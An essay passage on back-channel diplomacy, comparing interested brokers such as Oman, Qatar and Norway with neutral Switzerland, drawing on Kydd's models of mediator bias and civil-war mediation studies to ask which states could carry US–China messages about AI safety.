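# Oman, Qatar and Norway as Back Channels, and Whether Such States Suit AI Safety Contact

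## What a back channel is and how interested states differ from neutral ones

A back channel is a secret line of communication between adversaries that runs beside their official diplomacy or replaces it. Adversaries can run one by themselves, but often a third state opens it, carries the messages or hosts the meetings. That state may be neutral, like Switzerland, which has kept out of foreign wars and military alliances for two centuries. But some of the most sensitive messages of recent decades went through interested states, which have allies, neighbours to fear and money at stake. Oman, which gives American forces access to its bases and faces Iran across the Strait of Hormuz, brought American and Iranian officials together in secret. Norway, a founding member of NATO, hosted the talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Qatar,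 home to a large American air base, gave the Taliban an office while American troops were still fighting them.

Why enemies would trust an interested state with their secrets is now a practical question for AI safety. The United States and China may want to warn each other of accidents with dangerous AI systems, or to exchange test results and promises of restraint. If they need a third state to help, it is not obvious whether they should look for an interested state like Oman or a neutral one like Switzerland.

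### Channels, go-betweens and tracks

*Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) defines a back channel as official negotiation that the parties to a dispute conduct in secret, alongside an acknowledged "front channel" or in place of it. Henry Kissinger negotiated this way with the North Vietnamese in Paris, bypassing both the American ambassador there and the State Department. Back-channel negotiators are usually closer to their leader than regular diplomats are, so they can explore more options and commit sooner.

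A back channel may be only partly secret. Pruitt (2008) described a chain of intermediaries between the British government and Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party. The public knew that some members of the chain were talking to each other, but not that messages were passing between the government and Sinn Féin.

Wanis-St. John argues that leaders take on the trouble of a second, secret negotiation because it helps them manage four uncertainties. They do not know how much entering talks will hurt them, since merely sitting down with an enemy can count as recognising it. They also do not know what opponents of a deal will do to wreck it, what the other side really wants, or how the talks will end. PLO and Israeli officials met secretly as early as 1985, during a period when Israel outlawed such contacts and the PLO discouraged them. Wanis-St. John also found that a back channel can produce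 a breakthrough and still add to the uncertainties that led leaders to use it.

A back channel does not require a third state. Armenia's top security official once travelled to the Azerbaijani capital to get away from the mediators and arrange a ceasefire directly. A third state, here called a broker whatever the depth of its role, becomes useful when the parties dare not contact each other, or when a side would look weak if it announced its own concession. An earlier study, *Back Channel Diplomacy* (Wanis-St. John, 2002), defines the term more broadly to include secret talks between one party and an outside intervenor. This definition fits brokers better because much of their work is talking to each side separately.

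Brokers differ in how much they do. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight case studies and distinguished three roles. A communicator acts as a "telephone wire", starting contact and carrying offers. A formulator also invents solutions that the parties, tied to their public positions, cannot think of or cannot voice. A manipulator uses its own weight, through aid, threats or a tilt towards one side, to push the parties into agreement. The plainer pair of terms is facilitator and mediator. A facilitator supplies messages, rooms and logistics, as Romania did when it helped arrange the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977. A mediator also proposes terms and presses the parties, as Britain and the United States did over white-ruled Rhodesia in the late 1970s. (Zartman and Touval themselves count the formulator as a facilitator, so their line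 falls in a slightly different place.)

Diplomats have an older term, "good offices", for the more limited form of this work. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on disputes between states describes a third party that gives the disputants a channel and encourages them to resume negotiations. Switzerland did this for France and the Algerian independence movement between 1960 and 1962. Once the third party makes its own proposals, it is mediating. The legal textbook *International Dispute Settlement* draws the same distinction, describing a mediator as authorised and even expected to make new proposals. A state that both sides invited to pass on letters may be drafting them some months later, and the textbook concedes that in a real case it may be hard to tell when good offices ended and mediation began.

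Diplomats also sort talks by who is in the room. The American non-profit NTI, which runs meetings on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the usual scheme:

- **Track 1** is officials talking to officials, as when government delegations negotiate at the United Nations.
- **Track 1.5** mixes officials with private experts. The China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which ran from 2004 to 2019, brought serving officials and military officers together with retired officials and think-tank researchers.
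- **Track 2** is private experts alone, such as NTI's own dialogue between American and Russian specialists on cyber threats to nuclear weapons.

According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), people often call Tracks 1.5 and 2 "back channel" diplomacy. This usage obscures a difference in authority, because a back-channel envoy can make commitments for a government, while a professor at a Track 2 meeting cannot, however private the meeting. Wanis-St. John distinguishes between the two for this reason, but accepts that a secret Track 2 meeting becomes a back channel once leaders give the participants a mandate.

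### Neutral, impartial, disinterested

Much writing on mediation uses "neutral" for every quality one might want in a go-between. *The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025) describes the conventional view that neutrality means absence of bias and equal distance from the parties. That view conflates how a state behaves with where it stands in relation to the parties, and it uses a word that has a different meaning in international law.

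In law, neutrality is a wartime status. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), signed at The Hague, sets out what it involves on land. A neutral state must not let the warring states move troops or munitions convoys across its territory, recruit there, or set up military radio stations. It need not stop weapons exports to either side, but any restriction it imposes must apply to both. These duties apply to any state that stays out of a particular war, so Norway can be neutral in this sense as easily as Switzerland. A formally neutral state such as Switzerland also has a standing commitment, by law or declared policy, to stay out of wars and alliances in general.

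The convention contains no rules for go-betweens. Those are in another treaty signed the same day, the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1907), and they do not require neutrality. The signatories agreed to use the good offices or mediation of "friendly Powers" as far as circumstances allowed, and gave "strangers to the dispute" the right to offer help even during hostilities. Article 8 goes further and recommends a procedure in which each state in a dispute chooses a power of its own. The two states then leave the dispute to those powers and stop discussing it with each other for up to thirty days, unless they agree on another term.

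A broker is impartial if it treats the parties even-handedly. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation and distinguishes it from neutrality, on the ground that a UN mediator has to uphold certain universal principles. Under the same heading, it also requires that a mediator have no material interest in the outcome. This is a third property, disinterest, which depends on what the broker stands to gain or lose. A state can be perfectly fair in talks whose failure would ruin it. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, accordingly treated impartiality and interest as separate influences on whether mediation takes place and whether it works.

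Neutrality, impartiality and disinterest can each exist without the other two. The United States was legally neutral in the First World War until April 1917, but it was not very impartial or disinterested. Its factories and banks supplied mostly the Allies. In February 1916 President Wilson's adviser Edward House agreed on a memorandum with the British foreign secretary under which the United States would probably enter the war against Germany if Germany refused an American peace conference.

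By contrast, the Soviet Union was an interested state when it mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966. It led a military alliance, had supported India, and wanted to draw Pakistan away from China. Zartman and Touval nevertheless report the view that its premier, Alexei Kosygin, was neutral between the two countries at the talks, or "impartial" in the terms used here.

Disinterest on its own is harder to find. Norway came close to it in Guatemala, where, according to the Norwegian research institute CMI, it helped facilitate a peace agreement after the Cold War. Norway belonged to NATO but had little of its own at risk in Central America. A careless or sympathetic envoy could still have favoured one side. Zartman and Touval doubt that any mediating state is completely disinterested. Mediation takes money and political attention and puts a state's reputation at risk, and a state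 with nothing to gain would not bother.

A state that tries to be fair can still look biased to the parties. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, gives the example of Norway in Sri Lanka. Norway supported the peace secretariat and similar structures of the Tamil Tigers, the weaker side, so that they could negotiate properly, and this made it look more partial to the rebels than to the Sinhalese majority. Treating both sides identically would have risked undermining the weaker one. In an unequal conflict, there may be no way to act that everyone sees as fair.

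Svensson also objects to scholars who define mediators as impartial. If mediators are impartial by definition, nobody can find out whether a mediator's bias helps or hurts. The objection seems right, and it also applies to defining mediators as neutral or disinterested.

### Four kinds of interest

At least four things can make a broker interested rather than disinterested. It may be allied with one of the parties. It may have a stake in the outcome because the war threatens its trade or territory. It may have a special tie to one side, such as a shared religion, an old friendship or access to people nobody else can reach. Or it may need the standing that comes with the role.

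Zartman and Touval describe two motives for mediating. Some states mediate defensively, because the conflict is hurting them, while others use the dispute mainly to gain influence. Alliances and special ties exist before the mediation begins, and they explain why a broker can get a hearing more than why it wants one. Algeria's part in freeing the American hostages in Iran in 1981 shows that a state can have some of these interests without the others. Algeria was no ally of Washington, which was supporting its rival Morocco, but it had access to people close to Ayatollah Khomeini and seems to have hoped for American goodwill in return.

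| State | Alliance with a party | Stake in the outcome | Special tie to one side | Need for standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Founding member of NATO; ally of the United States, but not of Israel or the PLO | Slight in most of the conflicts it works on | Long friendship with Israel | High; peace work is a large part of its profile abroad |
| Qatar | No mutual-defence treaty, but host of the American base at Al Udeid | Shares its largest gas field with Iran | Contacts with Islamist movements, among them the Taliban and Hamas | High, and sharper after its neighbours blockaded it in 2017 |
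| Oman | No mutual-defence treaty, but American forces have access to its bases | Shares the Strait of Hormuz with Iran | Working relations with Tehran that survived the 1979 revolution | Real, though it seeks less publicity than Qatar |

A state's stake depends on the dispute. Norway's NATO membership would matter a great deal in a quarrel between Washington and Moscow but mattered far less in Guatemala. A distant conflict can also give a state a stake. Milton, Elkahlout and Tariq (2023), in *Qatar's evolving role in conflict mediation*, point out that Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Europe to look for other gas suppliers, which strengthened the Gulf producers, including Qatar.

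The four interests also lead a broker to want different things. A state whose tankers pass through a war zone wants the war to stop and may not much care on what terms. An ally cares about the terms, at least those that affect the alliance. A state that depends on its reputation as a go-between needs an agreement it can show, which may tempt it to push for a weak one, but it also needs both sides to be willing to use it again. Research on biased mediators, meaning those that prefer an outcome closer to one side's wishes, has mostly focused on alliances and ties. The need for standing is the interest that Norway, Qatar and Oman most clearly share.

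### Why small states want the work

Zartman and Touval found it unsurprising that small and medium-sized states seek to mediate, since they have few other foreign policy tools. Mediation makes these states useful to stronger allies but also more independent of them. It also helps them avoid taking sides when others press them to.

Qatar fits this closely. It lies between Saudi Arabia, its only neighbour by land, and Iran. According to Milton and colleagues, Qatar hedged by cultivating many relationships to avoid depending on any one, and deliberately worked to build a national brand. Mediation served both purposes and gave Qatar direct contact with Washington. That contact mattered most between 2017 and 2021, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others cut Qatar off and the American security guarantee became more valuable. The emir, Sheikh Tamim, was fairly open about the motive,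 telling the UN General Assembly in 2022 that mediation was central to Qatar's foreign policy and would help "solidify [its] reputation as an internationally reliable partner".

Qatari officials also give moral and religious reasons, and the country's constitution commits it to encouraging the peaceful settlement of disputes. It is hard to judge from outside how much these reasons matter. Al Otaibi (2025), in *Mediation in the Foreign Policy Arsenal of a Small State*, interviewed senior Qatari decision-makers and concluded that successful mediation had won Qatar recognition, even from the United States. The interviewees had an interest in remembering it that way, but outside evidence supports them on this point.

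Norway has justified its role in more idealistic terms. Jan Egeland, later a deputy foreign minister, argued in a 1989 book that a small, rich and popular country might do more for peace and human rights than a superpower or an old colonial power with its historical baggage. CMI judges that the next two decades bore this out at least partly, but that Norwegian mediation has since met more resistance as rising powers grew sceptical of Western models of peace-making. Stokke (2017), in *The Soft Power of a Small State*, describes Norway's image as a promoter of peace as a product of its foreign policy and a source of influence. A country can believe in peace work and also value the access to foreign ministers that it brings.

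In May 2017, officials from the Qatari and Norwegian foreign ministries met researchers in Oslo to compare the two countries' approaches to mediation. Harpviken and Barakat (2018), in *Comparing Qatari and Norwegian Models of Small State Conflict Mediation*, reported that the countries seem "a gulf apart" but have considerable similarities, and that their approaches might complement each other. They offered these findings as hypotheses for later research. Both countries are small, rich from oil and gas, and reliant on American military protection, and neither can force a settlement on anyone.

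Qatar and Norway differ most in how they use money and people. Qatar has put substantial funds into peace agreements to give the parties a reason to sign, and critics say this buys short-lived deals that don't address the causes of a conflict. A handful of senior figures have run its mediation, with few staff to monitor an agreement afterwards. Norway relies more on persuasion and has built up a group of experienced diplomats, supported by research institutes and charities.

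The Qatari model depends heavily on how others see a few leaders and their choices, and those views can change fast. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Qatar took sides in Libya and Syria. According to Milton and colleagues, these interventions damaged its reputation for neutrality and narrowed the range of conflicts in which the parties would accept it as a mediator, and its mediation did not fully recover until the US-Taliban talks.

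## Whether a mediator with a side can be believed

A mediator eventually has to tell one side something about the other that it cannot check, such as that the enemy will fight unless it gets more, or that a secret offer is genuine. The power to press the parties, which Zartman and Touval's manipulator relies on, does not make such a claim more believable, and a small state between two large ones has little of it anyway. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that, contrary to common sense, having nothing at stake does not make a mediator more believable on one important question, how willing the enemy is to fight.

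### Why a peacemaker exaggerates

The argument starts from the idea that many wars begin with a misjudgement. Fighting harms both sides, so both would usually prefer some settlement to a war. They could find it if each knew the other's resolve, meaning how willing it is to fight or bear losses before it concedes. A state that is unsure may gamble on offering only a small concession, which can lead to war if its opponent meant its threats.

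The opponent cannot prove that it will fight by saying so, because a bluffer would say the same thing. Sending the message through a mediator does not help either. If the listener trusted the mediator and the mediator believed whatever it heard, a weak state would bluff to the mediator. So Kydd assumes that the mediator has its own information, from research, contacts or intelligence.

Suppose this mediator wants only to prevent war and does not care who gets what. The listener will offer more if told that the opponent will fight, which makes war less likely, and will offer less if told that the opponent is weak, which makes war more likely. The mediator will therefore say that the opponent will fight, whatever it has actually learned, and a listener who understands its motives will learn nothing from the message.

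A mediator that favours the listener does not want it to concede for nothing, so it would say if it thought the opponent was bluffing. If it advises a concession, the listener therefore has reason to believe the opponent is not bluffing. A mediator that favours the opponent is the least credible, because it gains from the concession as well as from the peace.

Kydd illustrates this with two cases. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate, though he sympathised with Britain. Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta, that Britain would fight and the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians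 told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Russia's warning was more credible because Russia was known to favour Serbia.

The cases fit the argument, but Kydd picked them to illustrate it, so they cannot test it. NATO had been bombing Serbia for months by then, which may have persuaded Milosevic without any help from Russia. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the threat of invasion was unimportant. Haig's message was partly a threat about what the United States itself would do.

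### A worked example

Suppose A and B have to divide 100. If they fight, each can expect 50 minus its losses from the war. A would lose 10, and B would lose 10 if it is resolute or 40 if it is weak. B knows which it is, but A does not and puts the chance that B is resolute at 0.4. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

A resolute B expects 40 from a war and a weak B expects 10, so only those two offers make sense (assuming that B accepts when it is indifferent). Offering 40 avoids war and leaves A with 60. Offering 10 leaves A with 90 if B is weak, but leads to war if B is resolute, and A then gets 40. Offering 10 therefore gives A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, so A offers 10 and the probability of war is 0.4.

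Now add a mediator whose information about B is right 90% of the time. If it reports honestly and A believes it, A does the following:

| Mediator's report | Probability of this report | Chance that B is resolute, given the report | A's average from offering 10 | A's result from offering 40 | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B is resolute" | 0.42 | 0.86 | 47 | 60 | Offer 40 |
| "B is weak" | 0.58 | 0.07 | 87 | 60 | Offer 10 |

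War now happens only if B is resolute and the mediator wrongly reports weakness, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A's average rises from 70 to 75.4. B is no worse off, because a resolute B ends up with 40 either way and a weak B occasionally gets 40 by mistake.

The difficulty comes when the mediator learns that B is probably weak. If it tells the truth, A offers 10 and there is a 7% chance of war. If it lies, A offers 40 and there is no chance of war. A mediator that cares only about peace will lie. A knows this, ignores the mediator and goes back to offering 10, so the probability of war returns to 40%. An honest mediator would have prevented nine out of ten of these wars.

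Suppose instead that the mediator gives weight *w* to A's share and suffers a loss *L* if there is a war. Kydd values a war, from the mediator's point of view, at A's chance of winning, which is 50 here, and leaves out A's own costs of fighting. After a "weak" signal, telling the truth is then better for the mediator than lying if

0.54 × 90*w* + 0.04 × (50*w* − *L*) > 0.58 × 60*w*,

which simplifies to *L* < 395*w*. (If the mediator also shares A's costs of fighting, a war is worth 40*w* − *L* to it, and the limit is 385*w*.) After a "resolute" signal it has no reason to lie, because a small offer would probably cause a war and leave A worse off.

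The mediator needs only a slight bias toward A. If a war is as bad for the mediator as for A, a loss of 10, the mediator needs to care about A's share only about a fortieth as much as A does. But if the mediator is right only 70% of the time, A still has just enough reason to follow its advice, while the limit falls to *L* < 95*w*, so the mediator needs about four times as much bias. Reporting weakness is then more dangerous, and the mediator will take that risk only if it cares more about what A keeps.

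### What Kydd assumes

Kydd's own model is more general. B's losses from fighting can be anything from zero to some maximum, with every value equally likely, so A can choose among many offers. A prefers the status quo to fighting, as Argentina did once it held the islands, while B may not. The mediator receives a signal, possibly wrong, about whether B would rather fight than accept the status quo. The mediator always suffers some loss from war, so the model excludes mediators that want the conflict to continue.

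The mediator's statements are what economists call cheap talk, meaning they affect the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. Kydd leaves out bribes, threats and any later round in which the mediator might be punished for having lied. Kydd acknowledges that real mediators do much more than this, but most of them at some point warn a party that talks will fail unless it concedes.

This version sets an upper limit on the mediator's bias as well as a lower one. A mediator too attached to A's share would conceal B's resolve and let A run risks that A itself would refuse. Kydd calls this being "more royalist than the king". In the paper's illustrative numbers, the mediator's information is right only 60% of the time and a war harms it as much as it harms A. Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, those numbers mean that the mediator must care about A's share between about 0.78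 and 1.38 times as much as A does.

The less a mediator knows, the more biased it must be to be believed, so a badly informed one must be almost a partisan and a well-informed one can be close to even-handed. But as Kydd points out, a state that is close to A may have little new to tell A about B. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge British intentions well but made him useless to Argentina. The ideal mediator leans towards the state it is advising and has good contacts on the other side. Few states meet both conditions, although Oman, with its ties to Washington and Tehran, comes closer than most.

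Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, objects to the assumption that the mediator has information of its own. Until it has talked to the disputants, a third party has no obvious reason to know more about them than they know about each other. On this view, Margaret Thatcher's government convinced Haig that Britain would fight. The harder problem would then be getting the parties to be candid with the mediator, which Kydd does not address. The objection is strong against a go-between that only carries letters, but weaker against a state with embassies in both capitals and decades of dealings with both governments.

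The word "unbiased" also causes confusion. Kydd's unbiased mediator is indifferent between all possible settlements. Many people would also call a mediator unbiased if it wanted a fair compromise, though such a mediator is not indifferent. In a similar model by Robert Rauchhaus, a neutral mediator can speak credibly about resolve, but this mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements under discussion. Kydd (2005) noted in *The Honest Broker* that the two results do not necessarily conflict, because the definitions differ. Like both of these models, a third by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam implies that nobody should believe a mediator that only wants to avoid war.

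This considerably narrows the case against neutral states. A neutral government may be credible if it has a known view of what a reasonable settlement would look like, but not if it would welcome any terms that stop the fighting, at least when it warns one side about the other's resolve.

### When the doubt is about good faith

A government that receives a secret offer often has a different worry, which is whether the other side will keep its word. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) finds, as its earlier draft *The Honest Broker* did, that a mediator cannot build trust in a single round of talks if it is biased towards one side or cares only about promoting cooperation.

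In the 2005 draft, Kydd supposes that each side can either keep a bargain or break it. A trustworthy side prefers to keep it if the other does, while an untrustworthy side prefers to cheat. The mediator has some evidence about both sides, perhaps from how they behaved in an earlier dispute, and privately tells each whether to trust the other.

Suppose that B is reliable and only A is in doubt. The mediator gains 10 if both keep the bargain, 0 if there is no bargain, and *z* if A cheats B. It then learns that the probability of A keeping its word is only 0.2. If it warns B, there is no bargain and it gets 0. If it assures B that A is sincere, it can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8*z*, which is better than 0 unless *z* is below −2.5. A mediator that favours A will therefore give a false assurance, and so will one that merely likes agreements, for which *z* is zero. B can rely on the mediator only if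 the mediator would strongly dislike seeing B cheated.

Kydd calls a mediator "exploitation averse" if it would rather have no deal than see either side cheat the other. A mediator that wants a moderate settlement will often have this preference, because cheating makes an extreme outcome more likely. But to be believed, it must also not mind war too much, or it will again say whatever keeps the peace.

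Even here, a biased mediator can be useful. If it favours A, it can tell A the truth about B, because it does not want B to cheat A. But B cannot believe what the mediator says about A. When both sides need reassurance, a single biased mediator can reassure only the side it favours.

A mediator may exaggerate the danger when it warns of the other side's resolve, because it is asking the listener to concede something, but it may play the danger down when asking the listener to take a risk on the other side's good faith.

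| What the mediator wants | Can the listener believe it about the other side's resolve? | Can the listener believe it about the other side's good faith? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace on any terms | No | No |
| A better deal for the listener | Yes, if the bias is neither too weak nor too strong | Yes, but the other side cannot believe what it says about the listener |
| A better deal for the other side | No | No |
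| A moderate settlement, with neither side cheated | Not covered by Kydd in 2003; yes in Rauchhaus's model | Yes, if war is not too costly for the mediator |

The table describes mediators with no reputation to lose. Kydd also considers a mediator that works repeatedly and loses all future work once a side it vouched for breaks a bargain. A somewhat biased mediator may then be honest to protect its future role, but one with a strong enough bias will lie anyway. Kydd suggests that states which specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian countries, could have this incentive to be honest. President Clinton had much less of it at Camp David in 2000, when an Israeli–Palestinian settlement would have been an enormous prize and there might never be another such chance.

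This gives new importance to the need for standing that Norway, Qatar and Oman share. When such a state vouches for a message, an envoy or an offer, it stakes its reputation on it being genuine. A state whose influence depends on being asked to mediate again has more to lose from a false assurance than one with other sources of influence. But in Kydd's repeated game, a mediator never loses its job for saying that a side is untrustworthy, so concern for reputation could also make a mediator so cautious that it discourages a sincere offer.

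### Which mediators the parties accept

A state may have reason to accept a mediator that favours its enemy. In a draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) added a stage at which either party could refuse the mediator, and used Kosovo to explain why a party might accept. NATO wanted a mediator biased against NATO, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. A state that really will fight benefits when a credible mediator confirms this. A weak state would rather avoid the mediator's scrutiny, but it may also have to accept if others treat refusal as a sign of weakness.

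Later formal work was more favourable to biased mediators. *Biased Mediation* finds that parties who are seriously uncertain about each other will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too great. The favoured side gets more of whatever the two are dividing, and the other side gets a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Among mediators the parties accept, more biased ones promote peace as well as less biased ones.

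Salamanca reaches a similar conclusion for most situations. In this model, one side has private information, as a rebel group does about its own strength, and the other has to decide what to do, as a government does when considering reforms. The mediator's bias matters only when the two sides' interests are far apart but the informed side is still unlikely to misrepresent its position. In that case, a mediator that favours the uninformed side succeeds, while one that favours the informed side fails because it protects that side by passing nothing on.

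Salamanca also finds that the informed side would accept a mediator that favours its opponent if the two sides' interests are not too far apart, partly because refusing would reveal what it is trying to hide. If their interests are very far apart, the informed side prefers no mediation.

These results are more favorable to biased mediators than Kydd's work on trust, and to unbiased ones than Kydd's work on resolve. This is mainly because Salamanca's mediator commits in advance to a known rule for passing on information, so nobody has to wonder whether it will lie. No court could hold Qatar or Switzerland to such a rule, but a long record of discretion and accuracy is a partial substitute, so reputation again matters more than neutrality or bias alone.

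Mediators also choose whether to get involved. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argued that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, which Beber supports with qualitative evidence. If having a stake in a conflict makes states both more likely to mediate and worse at it, past mediators will be a poor sample of the states that could have mediated.

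Selection also makes it hard to compare biased and neutral mediators fairly. Allies of one side would look more effective than they are if they usually stepped in when that side was already prepared to settle, and less effective if they mostly stepped in when it was in trouble. Either pattern could produce a statistical difference that has nothing to do with whether anyone believed the mediator.

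### What the statistical studies found

Mediation seems to help. Kydd cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one. The effect of a mediator's bias is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from civil wars.

Svensson studied mediation in internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003, and treated a mediator as biased if it had earlier supported one side. Mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at bringing about negotiated settlements, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect on whether the parties reached one.

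Svensson's explanation is that a settlement gives rebels recognition and power, and the government fears they will break their promises and exploit both. The rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator from the government's camp. This may be compatible with Kydd's finding that bias prevents a mediator from building trust, despite the apparent contradiction. If the main obstacle is the government's distrust of the rebels, it is mostly the government that needs reassurance, and it can believe a mediator who is its friend. However, Svensson's data were not a test of Kydd's model.

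In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) examined the content of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Biased mediation was more likely than neutral mediation to lead to power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions on justice. Svensson reasoned that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so may hurry the parties into an agreement with few such provisions, while biased mediators try to protect their own side or use their access to it to extract concessions.

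Which side a mediator favoured affected the terms of the settlement. In Svensson's later summary, mediators that favoured rebels tended to produce settlements with political power sharing and outside guarantees, while those that favoured governments tended to produce settlements with territorial power sharing and amnesties for the government side. An amnesty can make it easier for leaders to stop fighting, but it also lets human-rights abusers go free.

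These results call for caution for two reasons. First, they cover what the parties wrote into their agreements, and the claim that such agreements are better relies on other research linking these provisions to lasting peace. Second, Svensson counted mediation as biased if any of the mediators was biased, so some of the successes came from teams that included a neutral mediator, which Svensson thinks may be especially effective.

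Sweden shows how a neutral can contribute. In the late 1980s it mediated between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter. This helped turn Washington from a backer of one side into a peace broker. Svensson reports that many people now see this as a more lasting achievement than the later Oslo channel.

Bias is also hard to measure because a state can be close to both parties. Burcu Savun's 2008 study of information and bias in mediation distinguished absolute bias, which is how far a mediator leans towards one side without considering the other, from relative bias, which takes into account its relationship with both. According to Menninga's *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024), Savun argued that relative bias matters more for the outcome. By the relative measure, a state with strong ties to both enemies would be less biased than a state with moderate ties to only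 one, even though it is much more involved.

A mediator's knowledge may matter apart from its bias. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are more effective, since combatants have reasons to mislead mediators. That fits the worked example, in which better information reduced both the risk of war and how much bias the mediator needed.

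Menninga studied civil war mediation between 1989 and 2005, when almost half of all efforts involved more than one mediator. Menninga measured balance by combining the biases of everyone on the mediating team. An effort is balanced if each side has a mediator that leans towards it. Balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. Large teams can send mixed messages or leave the difficult work to one another. The effect of balance on whether the agreement stopped the violence was less straightforward and did not follow Menninga's expectations.

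International organisations show a similar pattern. *Leanings and Dealings* covers all their mediation in civil wars from 1975 to 2004. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose member states stayed disinterested.

A balanced team of mediators has a clear advantage in theory, although Kydd did not model teams. If a mediator can speak truthfully to its own friend about the other side, two mediators, one friendly to each side, can reassure both. The 1907 Hague convention used a similar idea when it recommended that each state in a dispute choose a power to act for it. The two mediators must share what they know, however, and rivalry between them could hinder this.

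Lee found that the sum of a state mediator's impartiality and interest affected its chance of success, but neither quality did by itself. If that is right, ranking mediators by bias alone misses part of what makes them useful. An impartial state with no reason to persist may do no better than a determined but partisan one.

### From civil wars to rival great powers

The civil war results depend on an inequality between the two sides that does not exist between great powers. A government has international recognition and usually a stronger army, while rebels want recognition and may have to disarm to get peace, so a mediator's bias towards the government works differently from bias towards the rebels. The United States and China recognise each other, and neither will disarm as part of a deal. A deal between them would have no equivalent of amnesty or power-sharing provisions, and no outside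 state is strong enough to guarantee it by force.

A third party's ties to the disputants may also matter less in conflicts between states. Studying how mediation begins, Svensson found that these ties had a stronger effect on offers of mediation in civil conflicts than in interstate ones. Parties to civil wars accepted mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, but this pattern did not hold for states.

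Some evidence comes from disputes between states. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988. Gelpi found that a challenger did worse when it was allied to the mediator, as one would expect if mediators succeed by persuading their own friends to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers that could reward or punish an ally, so the challengers may have yielded to pressure without believing anything new. Kydd also reports that Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston examined 364 mediation efforts after 1945 and found that mediators from the same bloc tended to be more successful. Bercovitch and Houston attribute this partly to continuing relationships, which agrees with Kydd's argument about reputation.

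A small state that carries messages between two great powers cannot put much pressure on either, so Kydd's models, which leave pressure out, may describe its position better than the civil war data do, though nobody has tested them on this kind of case. The models' assumption about information fits less well, because great powers have large intelligence services and a small state can probably tell them little about each other's military strength or general willingness to fight.

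A mediator with a side may know more about whether a particular envoy speaks for the leadership or whether an offer is serious, but Kydd's work gives it no general advantage on such questions of good faith. The promising candidates are a state that wants a moderate outcome and strongly opposes cheating either power, a state with a valuable reputation to protect, or a pair of states that are each trusted by one side. Either of the first two kinds of state could be formally neutral or have a stake in the dispute.

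## What a neutral state provides: the Swiss channel between Washington and Tehran

Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. It can fairly be compared with Oman because both states have carried messages between the two enemies.

Switzerland does this work as a protecting power, a state that formally represents one country's interests in another where that country has no embassy. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) explains in *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* that such a mandate lets two estranged states keep low-level relations and gives their nationals consular help. All the states involved must agree to the mandate. The practice dates from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, according to Welti (2026) in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, and Switzerland represented as many as 35 countries during the Second World War.

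Most of the work is routine. According to the FDFA's *Embassy of Switzerland*, the embassy's Foreign Interests Section accepts emergency passport applications, helps detained Americans, pays out Social Security benefits and serves legal papers on the Iranian government. Roland Büchel, a Swiss member of parliament quoted in Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026), thinks people overstate the diplomatic side of the mandate.

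Switzerland also formally works for only one of the parties, though it passes messages both ways. It represents the United States in Tehran, while Pakistan represents Iran in Washington. Trita Parsi, who has written a book on Iran's secret diplomacy, told Democracy Now! that the Americans had asked for the Swiss ambassador's services and the Iranians had not. Iran treats the ambassador as a stand-in for the United States. Swissinfo's *Israel attacks* (2025) reported that Iran summoned the ambassador in that capacity in June 2025, after Israel had bombed Iran.

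A protecting power does not have to be neutral. Pakistan is not, and neither is Qatar, which represents American interests in Afghanistan. Some of what Switzerland provides in Tehran therefore comes from its legal role, and a state that is not neutral could provide it too if both governments accepted that state.

### How Switzerland got the mandate

Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. A few days later, the foreign ambassadors in Tehran met to discuss a response. Although Switzerland was neutral, its ambassador, Erik-Roger Lang, condemned the hostage-takers so sharply that some colleagues thought he went too far. Widmer (2020), in *Wie die Schweiz zu Donald Trumps Briefträgerin wurde*, reports that this won Lang respect in Washington, which soon asked Switzerland to take over some embassy work informally.

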